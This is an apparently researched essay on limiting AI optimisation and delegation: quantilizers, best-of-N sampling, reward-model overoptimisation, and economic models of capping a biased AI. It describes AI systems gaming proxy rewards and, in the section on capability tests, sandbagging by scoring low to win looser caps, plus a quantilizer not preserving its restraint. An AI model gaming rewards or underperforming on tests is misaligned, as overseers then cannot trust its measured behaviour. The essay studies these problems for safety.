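Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts from a distribution D of actions that the principal trusts. For the firm with the software-writing AI, D could be the changes its own engineers would make, each with the probability that an engineer would choose it. The AI ranks these changes by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities from D. At q = 1, it imitates the engineers. As q approaches 0, it takes the highest-scoring change that an engineer might make.

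MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market. A pure maximiser would ignore whether its trades caused a crash. A system that picks from the top 10% of the trades people make is much less likely to cause one, because very few human trades do.

A quantilizer with q = 1% discards 99% of the probability and multiplies what is left by 100. In general, the probability Q(a) that it takes any action a satisfies

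Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let h(a) be the harm from action a that the proxy overlooks, and suppose that it is never negative. If we multiply both sides by h(a) and add up over all the actions, we get

expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D

The principal doesn't have to know which actions are harmful or what the proxy gets wrong. Suppose one in a million of the engineers' changes would cause a disaster. With q = 1%, the AI's chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000 per change, even if every disastrous change scores in the top 1%.

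However, an AI system may make many changes. If each one really carries an independent one-in-10,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 changes is 63% (1 − 0.9999^10,000). For the engineers, the chance would be about 1% over the same number of changes.

Harm that takes several steps is a bigger problem for quantilizers. Suppose a disaster needs five particular steps in a row, and an engineer would take each of them one time in 100. The engineer would cause the disaster once in ten billion tries, but an AI that quantilizes each step separately at q = 1% could take all five with certainty. This may partly explain why Taylor found, as MIRI reports, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Quantilizing over whole plans instead would lower the chance to at most one in 100 million, but the firm would then need a trusted distribution of whole plans.

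### Setting q

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when a quantilizer is the maximin choice. The true value of an action is its proxy score U plus a hidden part I that the proxy leaves out. The principal knows only that the hidden part costs the trusted distribution no more than k on average. If the hidden part can be a loss but never a gain, a quantilizer guarantees at least

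(average U in the top q) − k/q

No strategy has a better worst case than the best quantilizer. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D, that action might carry all the hidden loss. An optimiser that always takes one action from a continuous range can therefore do arbitrarily badly, and so can a system that always takes the action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to human behaviour.

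To see how the best q depends on k, suppose the proxy scores in the trusted distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The top fraction q then averages 100 − 50q, so the guarantee is 100 − 50q − k/q, which is highest at q = √(k/50). If k is 0.5, the best q is 10% and the guarantee is 90, compared with 49.5 for pure imitation (q = 100%). Lowering q to 0.1% raises the average proxy score by about 5 points but reduces the guarantee to about −400. If k is 8, the best q is 40%, and once k reaches 50, pure imitation is best.

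A principal can also choose q from the amount of risk it will tolerate. If it accepts an expected hidden harm of at most r per decision, it sets q = k/r, so a more tolerant principal chooses a smaller q. The firm whose engineers cause a disaster once in a million changes would set q to 1% if it accepts a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster per change. But if it accepts only a 1% chance of disaster across all 10,000 changes, the engineers' own error rate already reaches that limit, so q has to be 1.

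The case for quantilizing depends heavily on the assumption that the proxy never underrates an action. Carey shows that if the part of an action's value that the proxy misses can be arbitrarily good but its losses are limited, the best guarantee comes from either full optimisation or pure imitation, not from anything in between. If that part is unlimited in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee. For example, an engineer might occasionally break a service and occasionally spot a critical flaw, with the harm and benefit roughly cancelling out. If the score doesn't count the flaws found, a quantilizer based on the engineer's behaviour may still break services but no longer find the flaws that made up for it.

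Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the AI learned from human play. In one, a two-dimensional robot had to hop forward, but its proxy rewarded leaning forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error to earn a reward, gamed the proxy in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers. The quantilizer with q = 1% also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks is therefore too generous. The theory didn't predict this pattern either, since its guarantee applied to one of the other games and not to the hopping game.

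Nobody seems to have a good way to choose q in practice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions come from and how to estimate the hidden error or pick an acceptable risk. Lowering q will seem to improve performance while the risk rises unnoticed, and then the system may fail suddenly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open whether an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns. *MONA* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on reward hacking, still described both the quantile and the distribution as hard to set.

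### Best-of-N, KL penalties and early stopping

Best-of-N sampling is the closest thing to a quantilizer in common use. A language model writes N answers to the same question, a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Any given answer has N chances to come up, so it is at most N times as likely to be returned as it would be with a single sample. N therefore corresponds to 1/q. With N = 100, the system returns a one-in-a-million answer at most once in 10,000 times.

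Capping inference compute, the compute a model uses when it answers, can therefore limit risk. Writing 100 answers takes about 100 times as much compute as writing one, so a cap on inference compute also limits how much selection can multiply the probability of a rare harm. Some laws use training compute as a threshold, but a cap on training compute does not guarantee this limit, because training changes the distribution that the answers come from.

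Selecting harder on a proxy, such as a reward model's score, can produce worse answers. Suppose that for the bottom 95% of answers by score, true quality equals the answer's rank, rising from 0 to 0.95. Suppose also that within the top 5%, quality falls steadily from 0.95 to 0 because the highest scores go to answers that fool the reward model.

| Candidates (N) | Average true quality |
|---|---|
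| 1 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.72 |
| 31 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

The best N is 6, and the principal would do better to take the first answer than the highest-scoring of 31. A quantilizer with q = 22% gets 0.78, slightly more than best-of-6, because it doesn't favour the highest scores within the top 22% it samples from.

Developers also limit optimisation during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the model to earn a high proxy reward but penalise its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, the same kind of penalty as in Goldilocks' Law. They can also use early stopping, which ends training before the proxy reward reaches its maximum. Marklund and colleagues point out that both methods can be understood as limiting how much the agent learns about its environment.

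KL also makes it possible to put a number on best-of-N, whose divergence from the base model is

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

in units called nats. This comes to 3.6 nats at N = 100 and 10 nats at N = 60,000. A quantilizer with q = 1% has a KL of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

But a KL limit protects much less than a quantilizer, because it limits the average departure from the base model rather than the departure on each action. If the base model would choose an action once in a billion times, a quantilizer with q = 1% can choose it at most once in ten million times, but a policy with a KL of only about 4.4 nats could choose it 24% of the time.

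### Measured overoptimisation

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimised language models of the GPT-3 family against the proxies and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL, these formulas fit the gold score:

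Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Under these formulas, the gain declines quite gently after the peak. It disappears when the KL reaches four times its peak value for best-of-N, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Since KL grows only with the logarithm of N, a developer has a lot of room for error in choosing N. If the peak is at N = 100, then 10 candidates give 86% of the maximum gain and 1,000 give 92%, and the gain disappears only at about five million. In the made-up example, however, 31 candidates were enough to eliminate the gain, so the room for error depends on how the proxy fails at its highest scores.

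Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is some evidence against the idea that more capable systems exploit a proxy more, although a fivefold difference in size between models of that period is a narrow test.

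The KL penalty gave no measurable benefit beyond early stopping. It made the gold score level off sooner, but at any given KL the gold score was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation, so a KL limit that suits one method may be wrong for the other.

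The proxies must have been wrong in some systematic way, because random noise alone can't explain the decline. If the errors are independent of true quality and both are normally distributed, true quality rises by a fixed share of any gain in proxy score, which is half if errors and quality have equal variance. More optimisation would then waste effort but never lower the gold score.

Later work found similar curves for direct alignment algorithms, which train a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for the models' habit of writing longer answers didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

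In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied how far to optimise against a proxy reward before true reward starts to fall. They generated 12,600 answers to each of 800 questions with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, scored them with small proxy reward models, and treated a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. Some of the proxies were trained on data with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where true reward rose and then fell, their algorithm found the peak. They also tested soft best-of-N, which picks one of N answers at random but favours those with higher proxy scores, whereas ordinary best-of-N always picks the highest-scoring one. In an artificial test where the proxy was misleading only for the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-N achieved 10% higher expected true reward than ordinary best-of-N, starting at an N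 of about 50.

Their theorem is that, for best-of-N and similar methods, true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. They conclude that reward hacking is inevitable, but the theorem also allows true reward to keep rising. The theorem seems too strong as stated, since it covers any bounded true reward. If true quality rises, dips and rises again as the proxy score goes up, true reward under best-of-N can do the same as N increases, and a developer who stops at the first peak may stop too early.

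Finding the peak also requires some measurements of true quality, which Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm needs for a one-time calibration. A developer can measure average quality by paying for better judges, but a sample of 12,600 answers will probably contain no example of a one-in-a-million harm. The N that gives the best average could make that harm many times more likely. Unlike the measured curves, the quantilizer's guarantee covers such rare harms.

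*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall in accuracy as N increased on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its remedy uses a second model, trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the second model predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike anything the reward model has learned to judge, so the system lowers the answer's score. With this correction, accuracy kept improving as N grew. If the result holds more widely, developers could safely use more compute by improving the selection rule. It may not, because most of what a principal cares about lacks the clear right answers that mathematics problems have.

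Best-of-N is only one way to use inference compute. A model can also reason for longer before it gives a single answer. No reward model is selecting among finished answers in that case, so the best-of-N curves don't show whether or where accuracy would peak.

### When the errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t². Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion answers. A policy that produces such an answer once in every 10,000 adds at least 100 to its average proxy score, yet its KL from the base model is only about 0.002 nats. Its other answers are unchanged, so the true value hardly changes despite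 the much higher proxy score.

A quantilizer blocks this trick. With q = 1%, these answers could appear at most once in ten billion times and would add almost nothing to the score. But Kwa and colleagues prove a related result about choosing at random among all answers above a proxy threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, the expected true value falls back to the base model's as the threshold rises, because nearly every answer at the very top is there due to a huge error. If the errors are independent and light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

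The practical danger may be smaller than the theorems suggest. Kwa and colleagues tested two open-source reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores from the larger model. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. A developer can also rule out the problem by capping the reward. However, Kwa and colleagues expect errors in real reward models to depend on quality, in which case light tails alone don't guarantee a good result. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason RLHF has worked so far.

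### Other objections

Every guarantee stated relative to a base distribution is only as good as that distribution. Developers can't sample actions directly from a careful engineer, so they use a model that imitates one, and it may give a harmful action a much higher probability than the engineer would. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) offers an explanation of why policies with high proxy reward and low real reward can have only a moderate KL divergence from such a model. The paper proposes that the imitator ask for help when it is uncertain. This seems sensible, but it uses human attention that the principal hoped to save.

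A quantilizer also resembles an optimiser that can communicate only a few bits. In a numbered list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution, the best of the first million will typically be about as good as a strategy from the top millionth, and 20 bits are enough to identify it. A perfect optimiser restricted to 20 bits of output would therefore do about as well as a quantilizer with q of one in a million. Anyone who thinks that restricting a superintelligent system's output can't make it safe might reject quantilizers for the same reason.

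The comparison is most damaging when the base distribution covers every possible strategy, since a short message could then start another, unrestricted optimiser. If the distribution covers only what engineers do, the worst that 20 bits can pick out is a decision an engineer would very rarely make. It would be bizarre for an engineer to build an unrestricted optimiser, so a quantilizer is unlikely to build one. But *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own restraint when it improves itself or builds new agents.

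The last objection is that limiting an AI system's capabilities also limits the value it can produce, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. How much value is lost depends on the task. If only one in a billion of the research plans scientists might write would lead to a cure for some disease, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to have a good chance of finding it. At that setting, any disaster that the scientists would cause once in a billion times could become certain. But for routine software changes, the firm may only need work as good as its engineers' best 1%.

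## Whether to delegate to an AI that is abler but imperfectly aligned

People often delegate decisions to agents who don't quite share their aims. An investor may use a financial adviser who knows more than she does, even though she would rather not pay the adviser's fees. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Levinstein and colleagues work out when it makes sense to delegate to an AI system in the same way. The principal weighs how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how close its values are to hers, and its reach, meaning the acts it can take and the problems it faces. She may be unsure of all three, and she delegates if doing so has higher expected utility than not delegating.

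### Trusting the AI with every decision

In a simple example, a manager and an AI have the same goals and differ only in their beliefs. There are two possible states, a and b, which the manager thinks are equally likely. The AI assigns a probability of 80% to a when the state is a, and 90% to b when the state is b. One bet pays 1 in state a and loses 1 in state b, and a second bet does the reverse. If the manager chooses for herself, either bet is worth 0 to her. If she delegates, the AI takes the first bet in state a and the second in state b, so it always wins and delegation is worth 1.

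The AI is never certain, but it always considers the actual state more likely than the other. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, describe an "anti-expert" that gives the actual state only a 20% probability. It would pick the losing bet every time, so delegating to it would be worth −1.

To be willing to delegate any decision whatsoever, the manager must totally trust the AI:

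E[X | the AI's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t

Total trust means that if the manager learns that the AI expects X to be at least t, she expects that too. Dorst and colleagues proved that total trust is equivalent to willingness to delegate every decision when the manager and the AI share values. An example shows why delegating every decision requires total trust. Suppose that whenever the AI expects a software migration to save at least 10, the manager expects it to save only 6. If the AI has to choose between the migration and a sure gain just under 10, it will choose the migration whenever its estimate is 10 or more, and she expects those migrations to save only 6 on average. She would do better to take the sure gain every time, so she shouldn't delegate this decision.

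Total trust doesn't require her to copy the AI's opinions. In the blog post *Local Trust*, a forecaster gives a 75% chance of rain, and a listener who hears this settles on 70%. The listener would still rather let the forecaster decide than decide without the forecast.

Before delegating to an AI, a principal has to trust its estimates of amounts, such as the size of a loss, as well as its probabilities. Dorst and colleagues construct a case with three states in which the principal trusts an expert about how likely every event is, even conditional on other events. A bet pays 29 in the first state and loses 3 or 13 in the other two. The expert always accepts the bet, but the principal expects to lose 0.26 on it.

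Dorst and colleagues also show that total trust amounts to expecting the AI's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own, on any reasonable measure of accuracy. An AI that knows more about code than the manager but less about what customers will tolerate would probably fail this test.

### When values differ

Herrmann and colleagues then let the AI have a different utility function. They prove that the manager should be willing to delegate every decision only if the AI shares every strict preference between acts that she would have if she learned exactly what it believes and wants.

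The proof turns any disagreement into a decision that she shouldn't delegate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI cares too much about speed and would choose a quick fix over the thorough one she wants. The decision is between two plans that differ only in that case, where one leads to the quick fix and the other to the thorough one. The AI would then choose the wrong plan, and nothing makes up for it in the other 99% of cases, because both plans have the same outcome there. If the quick fix is worse for her by 5, delegating this decision leaves her worse off by 0.05 on average.

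That loss is tiny. The theorem shows that slightly misaligned systems fail a test which allows no expected loss on any conceivable decision, but it does not show that they do great harm. The proof assumes a very rich set of decisions, including artificial ones like the choice between those two plans, and an AI that is certain of its own beliefs and values. The AI in the two-state example lacks that certainty, which is why the manager could totally trust it without sharing its probabilities.

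### Delegating one kind of decision

Few firms need an AI they can trust with everything. In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, the manager faces only bets on rain, such as a ticket that costs x and pays 1 if it rains. She puts the chance of rain at 50%. The AI's forecast will be either 60% or 40%, and she considers the AI badly underconfident, because she is sure that it will rain if the forecast is 60% and that it won't if the forecast is 40%.

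The AI buys a ticket if the price is no higher than its own probability of rain. It always buys at prices up to 0.40 and never buys above 0.60, and she would do the same in both cases. At prices in between, the AI buys only when it is going to rain. At a price of 0.50, for example, delegating is worth 0.25 and choosing for herself is worth 0. She should therefore delegate at any price.

They still disagree. If the ticket cost 0.90 and she knew the AI's forecast was 60%, she would buy it and the AI would not. But without the forecast she wouldn't buy it either, so delegating leaves her no worse off. She would do better than by delegating if the AI honestly reported its forecast and she then decided for herself.

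Here she and the AI have the same utility function and disagree only in their beliefs. To make their values differ too, suppose the AI gets a private benefit of b from every ticket it buys, so that it will pay up to b more than its probability. As long as b is at most 0.1, delegation is still never worse than deciding alone at any price. At b = 0.2, the AI always buys tickets priced between 0.50 and 0.60, on which she expects to lose. However, if all prices from 0 to 1 are equally likely, delegation is worth 0.17 − b²/2 on average, while deciding alone is worth 0.125. Delegating every ticket is therefore better on average until b reaches 0.3, though at b = 0.2 she would do better still by deciding on tickets priced between 0.50 and 0.60 herself.

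### How reach changes the problems

Reach matters because a more capable AI might find investments the manager would never hear of, or enter high-stakes automated negotiations she would have stayed out of. The manager then has to compare her results on the problems she would face with the AI's results on the problems it would face.

Herrmann and colleagues isolate this effect with an example in which the manager and the AI have the same beliefs and values. Both open any box whose average payoff is zero or more. All the payoffs in a box are equally likely, and so are all the boxes within someone's reach.

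| Box | Possible payoffs | Average | Opened? | Within reach of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Yes | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Yes | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | No | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Yes | AI only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Yes | AI only |

Each decision-maker's score is its loss minus its gain, so lower is better. The loss is the average size of its mistakes, counting losses in opened boxes and winnings missed in unopened ones. The gain is the average winnings from opened boxes. The manager scores 2.56 − 2.67 = −0.11 and the AI scores 1.53 − 3.10 = −1.57, so she should delegate.

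Plain expected value gives the same answer, with 0.67 per box for the manager and 1.90 for the AI. The AI could keep up to 1.23 per box for itself and still be worth using. Herrmann and colleagues point out that even an AI that tried to minimise the manager's payoff would be worth using if its worst option were better for her than her own best one.

Greater reach can also make a perfectly aligned AI worse than no AI. If boxes 4 and 5 held nothing worth opening, the AI would average 0.4, less than the manager gets alone. This is because the boxes arrive at random; if the AI could choose its box, extra boxes would never lower an aligned AI's average.

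The score isn't a safe substitute for expected value, because it counts missed winnings twice, both by adding them to the loss and by leaving them out of the gain. Take a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 12. Refusing it scores 5 and accepting it scores 1. Lower scores are better, so an AI that always accepts gets the better score, even though accepting loses 1 on average. One of the paper's own examples has the same problem. An agent charges a fixed fee of 50 to decide whether to open a box that holds −400, 25, 100 or 225. Hiring the agent gets the better score, but its decisions bring in only about 23 on average, so the principal would lose about 27 by delegating and nothing by leaving the box shut.

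### Older theory, where the bias is known

Economists had studied delegation for decades, usually assuming that the principal knows how far the agent's interests differ from hers. In the model of Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the principal's favourite project earns her B and the agent's favourite earns her αB on average, where α measures how well their interests match. She finds out what the projects are worth with probability E and the agent does so with probability e. Leaving out the cost of finding out, her expected payoffs are

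Keeping authority: EB + (1 − E)eαB

Delegating: eαB + (1 − e)EB

Keeping authority gives her Ee(1 − α)B more than delegating, because it matters who decides only if both are informed. With B = 100, α = 0.7, E = 0.5 and e = 0.4, she gets 64 if she keeps authority and 58 if she delegates. But an agent that she can't overrule has more reason to investigate. If delegation raises e to 0.8, and she still investigates as much as before, delegating gives her 66.

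This reason for delegating may be weak for an AI, whose effort depends largely on how much compute the firm gives it. Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions, applies better to AI. When the principal is uninformed (E = 0), her payoff is the same whether or not she delegates, because she approves whatever the agent proposes. A firm whose engineers are too busy to read the AI's changes before approving them has already given up real authority. Approving blindly makes sense in this model only because the agent's favourite project never hurts the principal, which a firm can't assume about an AI.

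The principal could instead ask the AI for advice and make the decision herself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares this with delegation. In the standard example, the right action is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and only the agent knows it. The agent wants an action that is higher by a bias b, and the principal's loss is the square of the distance from the right action. If b is 0.1 and the agent decides, she loses 0.01. If the agent only advises, it has a reason to exaggerate and she has a reason to discount what it says. It can credibly tell her only whether the number is above or below 0.3, and she loses about 0.031 on average. With no advice she loses an average of 0.083.

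Dessein's general result is that delegation beats advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. He also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. But advice and delegation lead to the same outcome in *Accept or Reject*, where the principal can only approve or refuse a project and has no information of her own. Herrmann and colleagues' boxes and bets are choices of this kind.

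Uncertainty about the bias weakens the case for delegation. If b is 0 with a probability of 75% and 0.4 otherwise, it still averages 0.1, but the expected loss from delegation is 0.04, four times what it would be if b were known to be 0.1. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) note in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* that Dessein's result need not hold when the conflict depends on something only the agent knows. In their laboratory experiment, workers and managers had the same interests in three states and opposed interests in a fourth, and only the workers knew the state. The workers almost always told the truth when interests matched and distorted it when they didn't. Managers often kept authority and relied on advice, and making conflict more likely had no clear effect on that choice. An AI's advice could be more or less honest than that of the human subjects.

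### If the principal is risk-averse

Risk aversion doesn't always count against delegation. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, so a manager who always opens it gets 2 on average. Before deciding whether to open it, the AI learns one value that the box doesn't hold. But half the time it values opening the box at 4 more than she does, and half the time at 3 less. Delegating would get her 2.33 on average if the AI shared her values, but gets her only 1.92 because it doesn't, so a risk-neutral manager should keep the decision.

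However, the AI opens a losing box only one time in six, and the manager does so one time in three. With the exponential utility function used earlier and a = 0.02, the certainty equivalent is 1.73 for delegating and 1.71 for deciding alone, so she should now delegate. At a = 0.1, the figures are 0.99 and 0.55.

Both theorems about delegating everything still hold if the manager's caution comes from a concave utility function, but the AI then has to share that function to count as aligned. An AI that maximises her average payoff would open box 2 in the table, which gains nothing on average, whereas a risk-averse manager would leave it shut.

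If she instead gives worse outcomes extra weight, as in Buchak's theory, total trust is no longer enough. Suppose the AI is equally likely to forecast a 60% or a 40% chance of rain, and its forecasts are exactly right. A bet wins 1 if it rains and loses 1.2 if it doesn't. The AI accepts only when it forecasts 60%, so delegation gives a 30% chance of winning 1, a 20% chance of losing 1.2 and otherwise nothing. The average is 0.06, but with the risk function r(p) = p² the value is

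−1.2 + 0.64 × 1.2 + 0.09 × 1 = −0.34

Refusing the bet is worth 0, so she keeps the decision even though she shares the AI's values and totally trusts it.

### Rare disasters and unpredictable systems

Herrmann and colleagues assume that the AI has consistent beliefs and maximises expected utility. They accept that neural networks rarely behave like this, but argue that if universal delegation is hard to justify even with such an agent, it must be harder with an opaque one. This argument is reasonable, but it supports their warning about universal delegation better than their case for limited delegation. A manager who delegates because the AI does well on average has to predict what it will do across many problems, which is difficult if its choices shift with the context.

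Their framework also doesn't treat catastrophe separately. In the scoring model, turning down a gamble always yields zero, so an AI that refuses every offer can't do any damage. But a real system with access to a firm's servers can expose the firm to an attack before it makes any decision. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe tasks partly by how serious a failure would be, whether anyone can verify the result and whether its effects can be undone. They would put stricter limits on an AI that deletes a database than on one that drafts an email. A manager who uses the formal model has to build all of this into the payoffs.

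The result can depend heavily on those payoffs. In the five-box example, if one in 10,000 of the problems the AI meets ends in a disaster, the disaster has to cause a loss of about 12,300 to cancel the advantage of delegating for a risk-neutral manager. For a risk-averse manager with a = 0.02, a loss of about 270 is enough.

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn whether to delegate by trying both options repeatedly and shifting towards the one that gives better results. In their preliminary simulations this usually led to the right choice, though they say such learning is less useful as the stakes rise. If one trial in 10,000 ends in disaster, the principal has about a 90% chance of seeing no disasters in 1,000 trials.

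## Setting a cap when the AI's bias and capability are unknown

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* compares using an AI with not using it. A firm can also delegate a decision to an AI but set a cap, an upper limit on what the AI may do, spend or access. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a working paper from September 2026, Dirk Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Stephen Morris work out where to set the cap when the firm doesn't know the AI's bias or capability.

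Economists call the choice of a permitted range the delegation problem. Bengt Holmström, whose work on it includes *On The Theory of Delegation*, studied a principal who faces a better-informed agent with different preferences. Trade agreements are an example, because each government knows its own circumstances best and the others may be unable to pay it to keep its tariffs low. *The Theory Of Optimal Delegation With An Application To Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2011) gives conditions under which the best agreement simply caps the tariff.

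### The best cap for a known bias

Suppose a firm's AI rents server capacity. As in Dessein's example, only the AI knows the right amount, θ, which is between 0 and 1, and the firm's loss is the squared difference between the amount rented and θ. Without a cap, the AI rents θ + b, where b is its bias, and the firm's loss is b². With a cap of a, the AI rents the smaller of θ + b and a.

Raising the cap slightly makes a difference only when the AI is up against it. If θ is below the cap by less than b, the AI is renting too much, and a higher cap makes this worse. If θ is above the cap, the AI is renting too little, and a higher cap helps. The two effects balance when these ranges of θ are equally long, which means that 1 − a = b. The rule for any b up to one half is therefore

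best cap = 1 − b

For any cap between b and 1, the expected loss is

ab² − 2b³/3 + (1 − a)³/3

With b = 0.25, the results are:

| What the firm allows | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| No cap | 0.0625 |
| Cap of 1 | 0.052 |
| Cap of 0.75 | 0.042 |
| Cap of 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| No AI (the firm always rents 0.5) | 0.083 |

The best cap reduces the loss by a third. A cap of 0.5 is no better than no cap, because the AI then rents too little whenever θ is above 0.5. Setting the cap 0.25 too low adds twice as much to the loss as setting it 0.25 too high.

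A cap can also make an AI worth using when it otherwise wouldn't be. Without a cap, the firm does better with no AI once b exceeds about 0.29. With the best cap, the AI is worth using until b reaches 0.5, where the cap is also 0.5 and the AI rents exactly that amount every time.

If the firm can shape the AI's reward, it may not need a cap. A penalty of 2b for each unit rented exactly cancels a known bias of b, so the AI rents θ and the loss is zero. But this works only if the AI weighs the penalty against its own aims exactly as in the formula, whereas a cap works whatever the AI's aims are, as long as the AI can't get around it.

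### When an able AI can pass for a weaker one

Developers' safety policies already tie access to test results. In the first example from Bergemann and colleagues, an AI with capability c can rent up to c, which is at most 1. The firm doesn't know c but knows how bias varies with capability. It tests the AI and sets a cap based on the score.

An AI can deliberately score below its true capability, which is called sandbagging, but it can't score above it. The firm's cap must therefore stay the same or loosen as measured capability rises. If a lower score earned a looser cap, a more capable AI would underperform to get it.

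How much this matters depends on whether abler systems are more or less biased. Say half of all systems are weak (c = 0.8) and half are strong (c = 1), and one group has a bias of 0.1 while the other has a bias of 0.4. The expected losses are:

| Case | Ideal limits (weak, strong) | Full knowledge | Testing | One common cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias falls from 0.4 to 0.1 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.047 |
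| Bias rises from 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

If more capable AIs are less biased, testing capability works as well as knowing both capability and bias, because the score also shows how aligned the AI is. A weak, more biased AI would benefit from the looser cap but can't score high enough to get it, and a strong AI has no reason to score low.

If bias rises with capability, the firm would like to cap the strong AI at 0.6 and let the weak one use all of its 0.8. But the strong AI would then deliberately score low on the test and rent up to 0.8, and the expected loss would be 0.049. The firm does better by ignoring the test and setting one cap of about 0.71 for both. Bergemann and colleagues prove that testing has no benefit whenever bias rises steadily with capability. The best common cap is then one minus the root-mean-square bias of the systems able to exceed it, unless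 it is better to leave even the most capable system uncapped.

Bias could also rise and then fall as capability increases. In one of the paper's illustrations, it is 0.08 for the weakest and strongest systems but 0.48 for those in the middle. If the firm knew each system's capability and bias, it would restrict the middle systems most. If it applied the same caps based on scores, some of those systems would pass for weaker ones. The firm does best by setting the same cap for a range of middling scores and loosening it only for the highest scores. Only a very capable system can get those scores, so they are good evidence of low bias.

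These results cover only simple caps. A permitted range with gaps could sometimes do better, but caps came close to the best possible result in the paper's simulations.

The firm also has to commit to its caps before the test. When bias rises with capability, a high score indicates a more biased AI, so the firm will be tempted to tighten the cap afterwards. An AI that expected this would deliberately score low. The harder problem in practice is probably that nobody knows how bias varies with capability. The earlier disagreement over whether more capable systems better serve what people want is also about which row of the table applies.

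### When only the bias is unknown

In the paper's second example, the AI can rent any amount and the firm is unsure only of its bias. If the firm gives it full discretion, the expected loss is the average of b², which equals

(mean bias)² + variance of the firm's beliefs about the bias

Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. The mean is 0.25 and the variance is 0.0225, so the expected loss is 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.085, slightly worse than no AI. The best cap is

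1 − √((mean bias)² + variance)

as long as no possible bias is larger than this cap. Here the cap is about 0.71, and it reduces the loss to 0.047.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that the firm can't do better than a single cap by offering several permitted ranges and letting the AI's choice reveal its bias. They replace each range with a cap that the AI choosing it would like equally well, and show that this leaves the firm no worse off. But a more biased AI then gets a looser cap, which is the opposite of what the firm wants, so a single cap in between is at least as good.

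A penalty does better than a cap here too, if the AI responds to it as the model assumes. A penalty of 0.5 per unit, twice the mean bias, leaves only the variance, for a loss of 0.0225. But a company that deploys someone else's AI may be unable to change the AI's rewards.

### Better alignment and better interpretability

Bergemann and colleagues treat a lower mean bias as better alignment and a lower variance as better interpretability. The two are substitutes because they affect the cap only through the sum of the squared mean and the variance. An AI with a known bias of 0.29 gets nearly the same cap as one whose bias is either 0.1 or 0.4.

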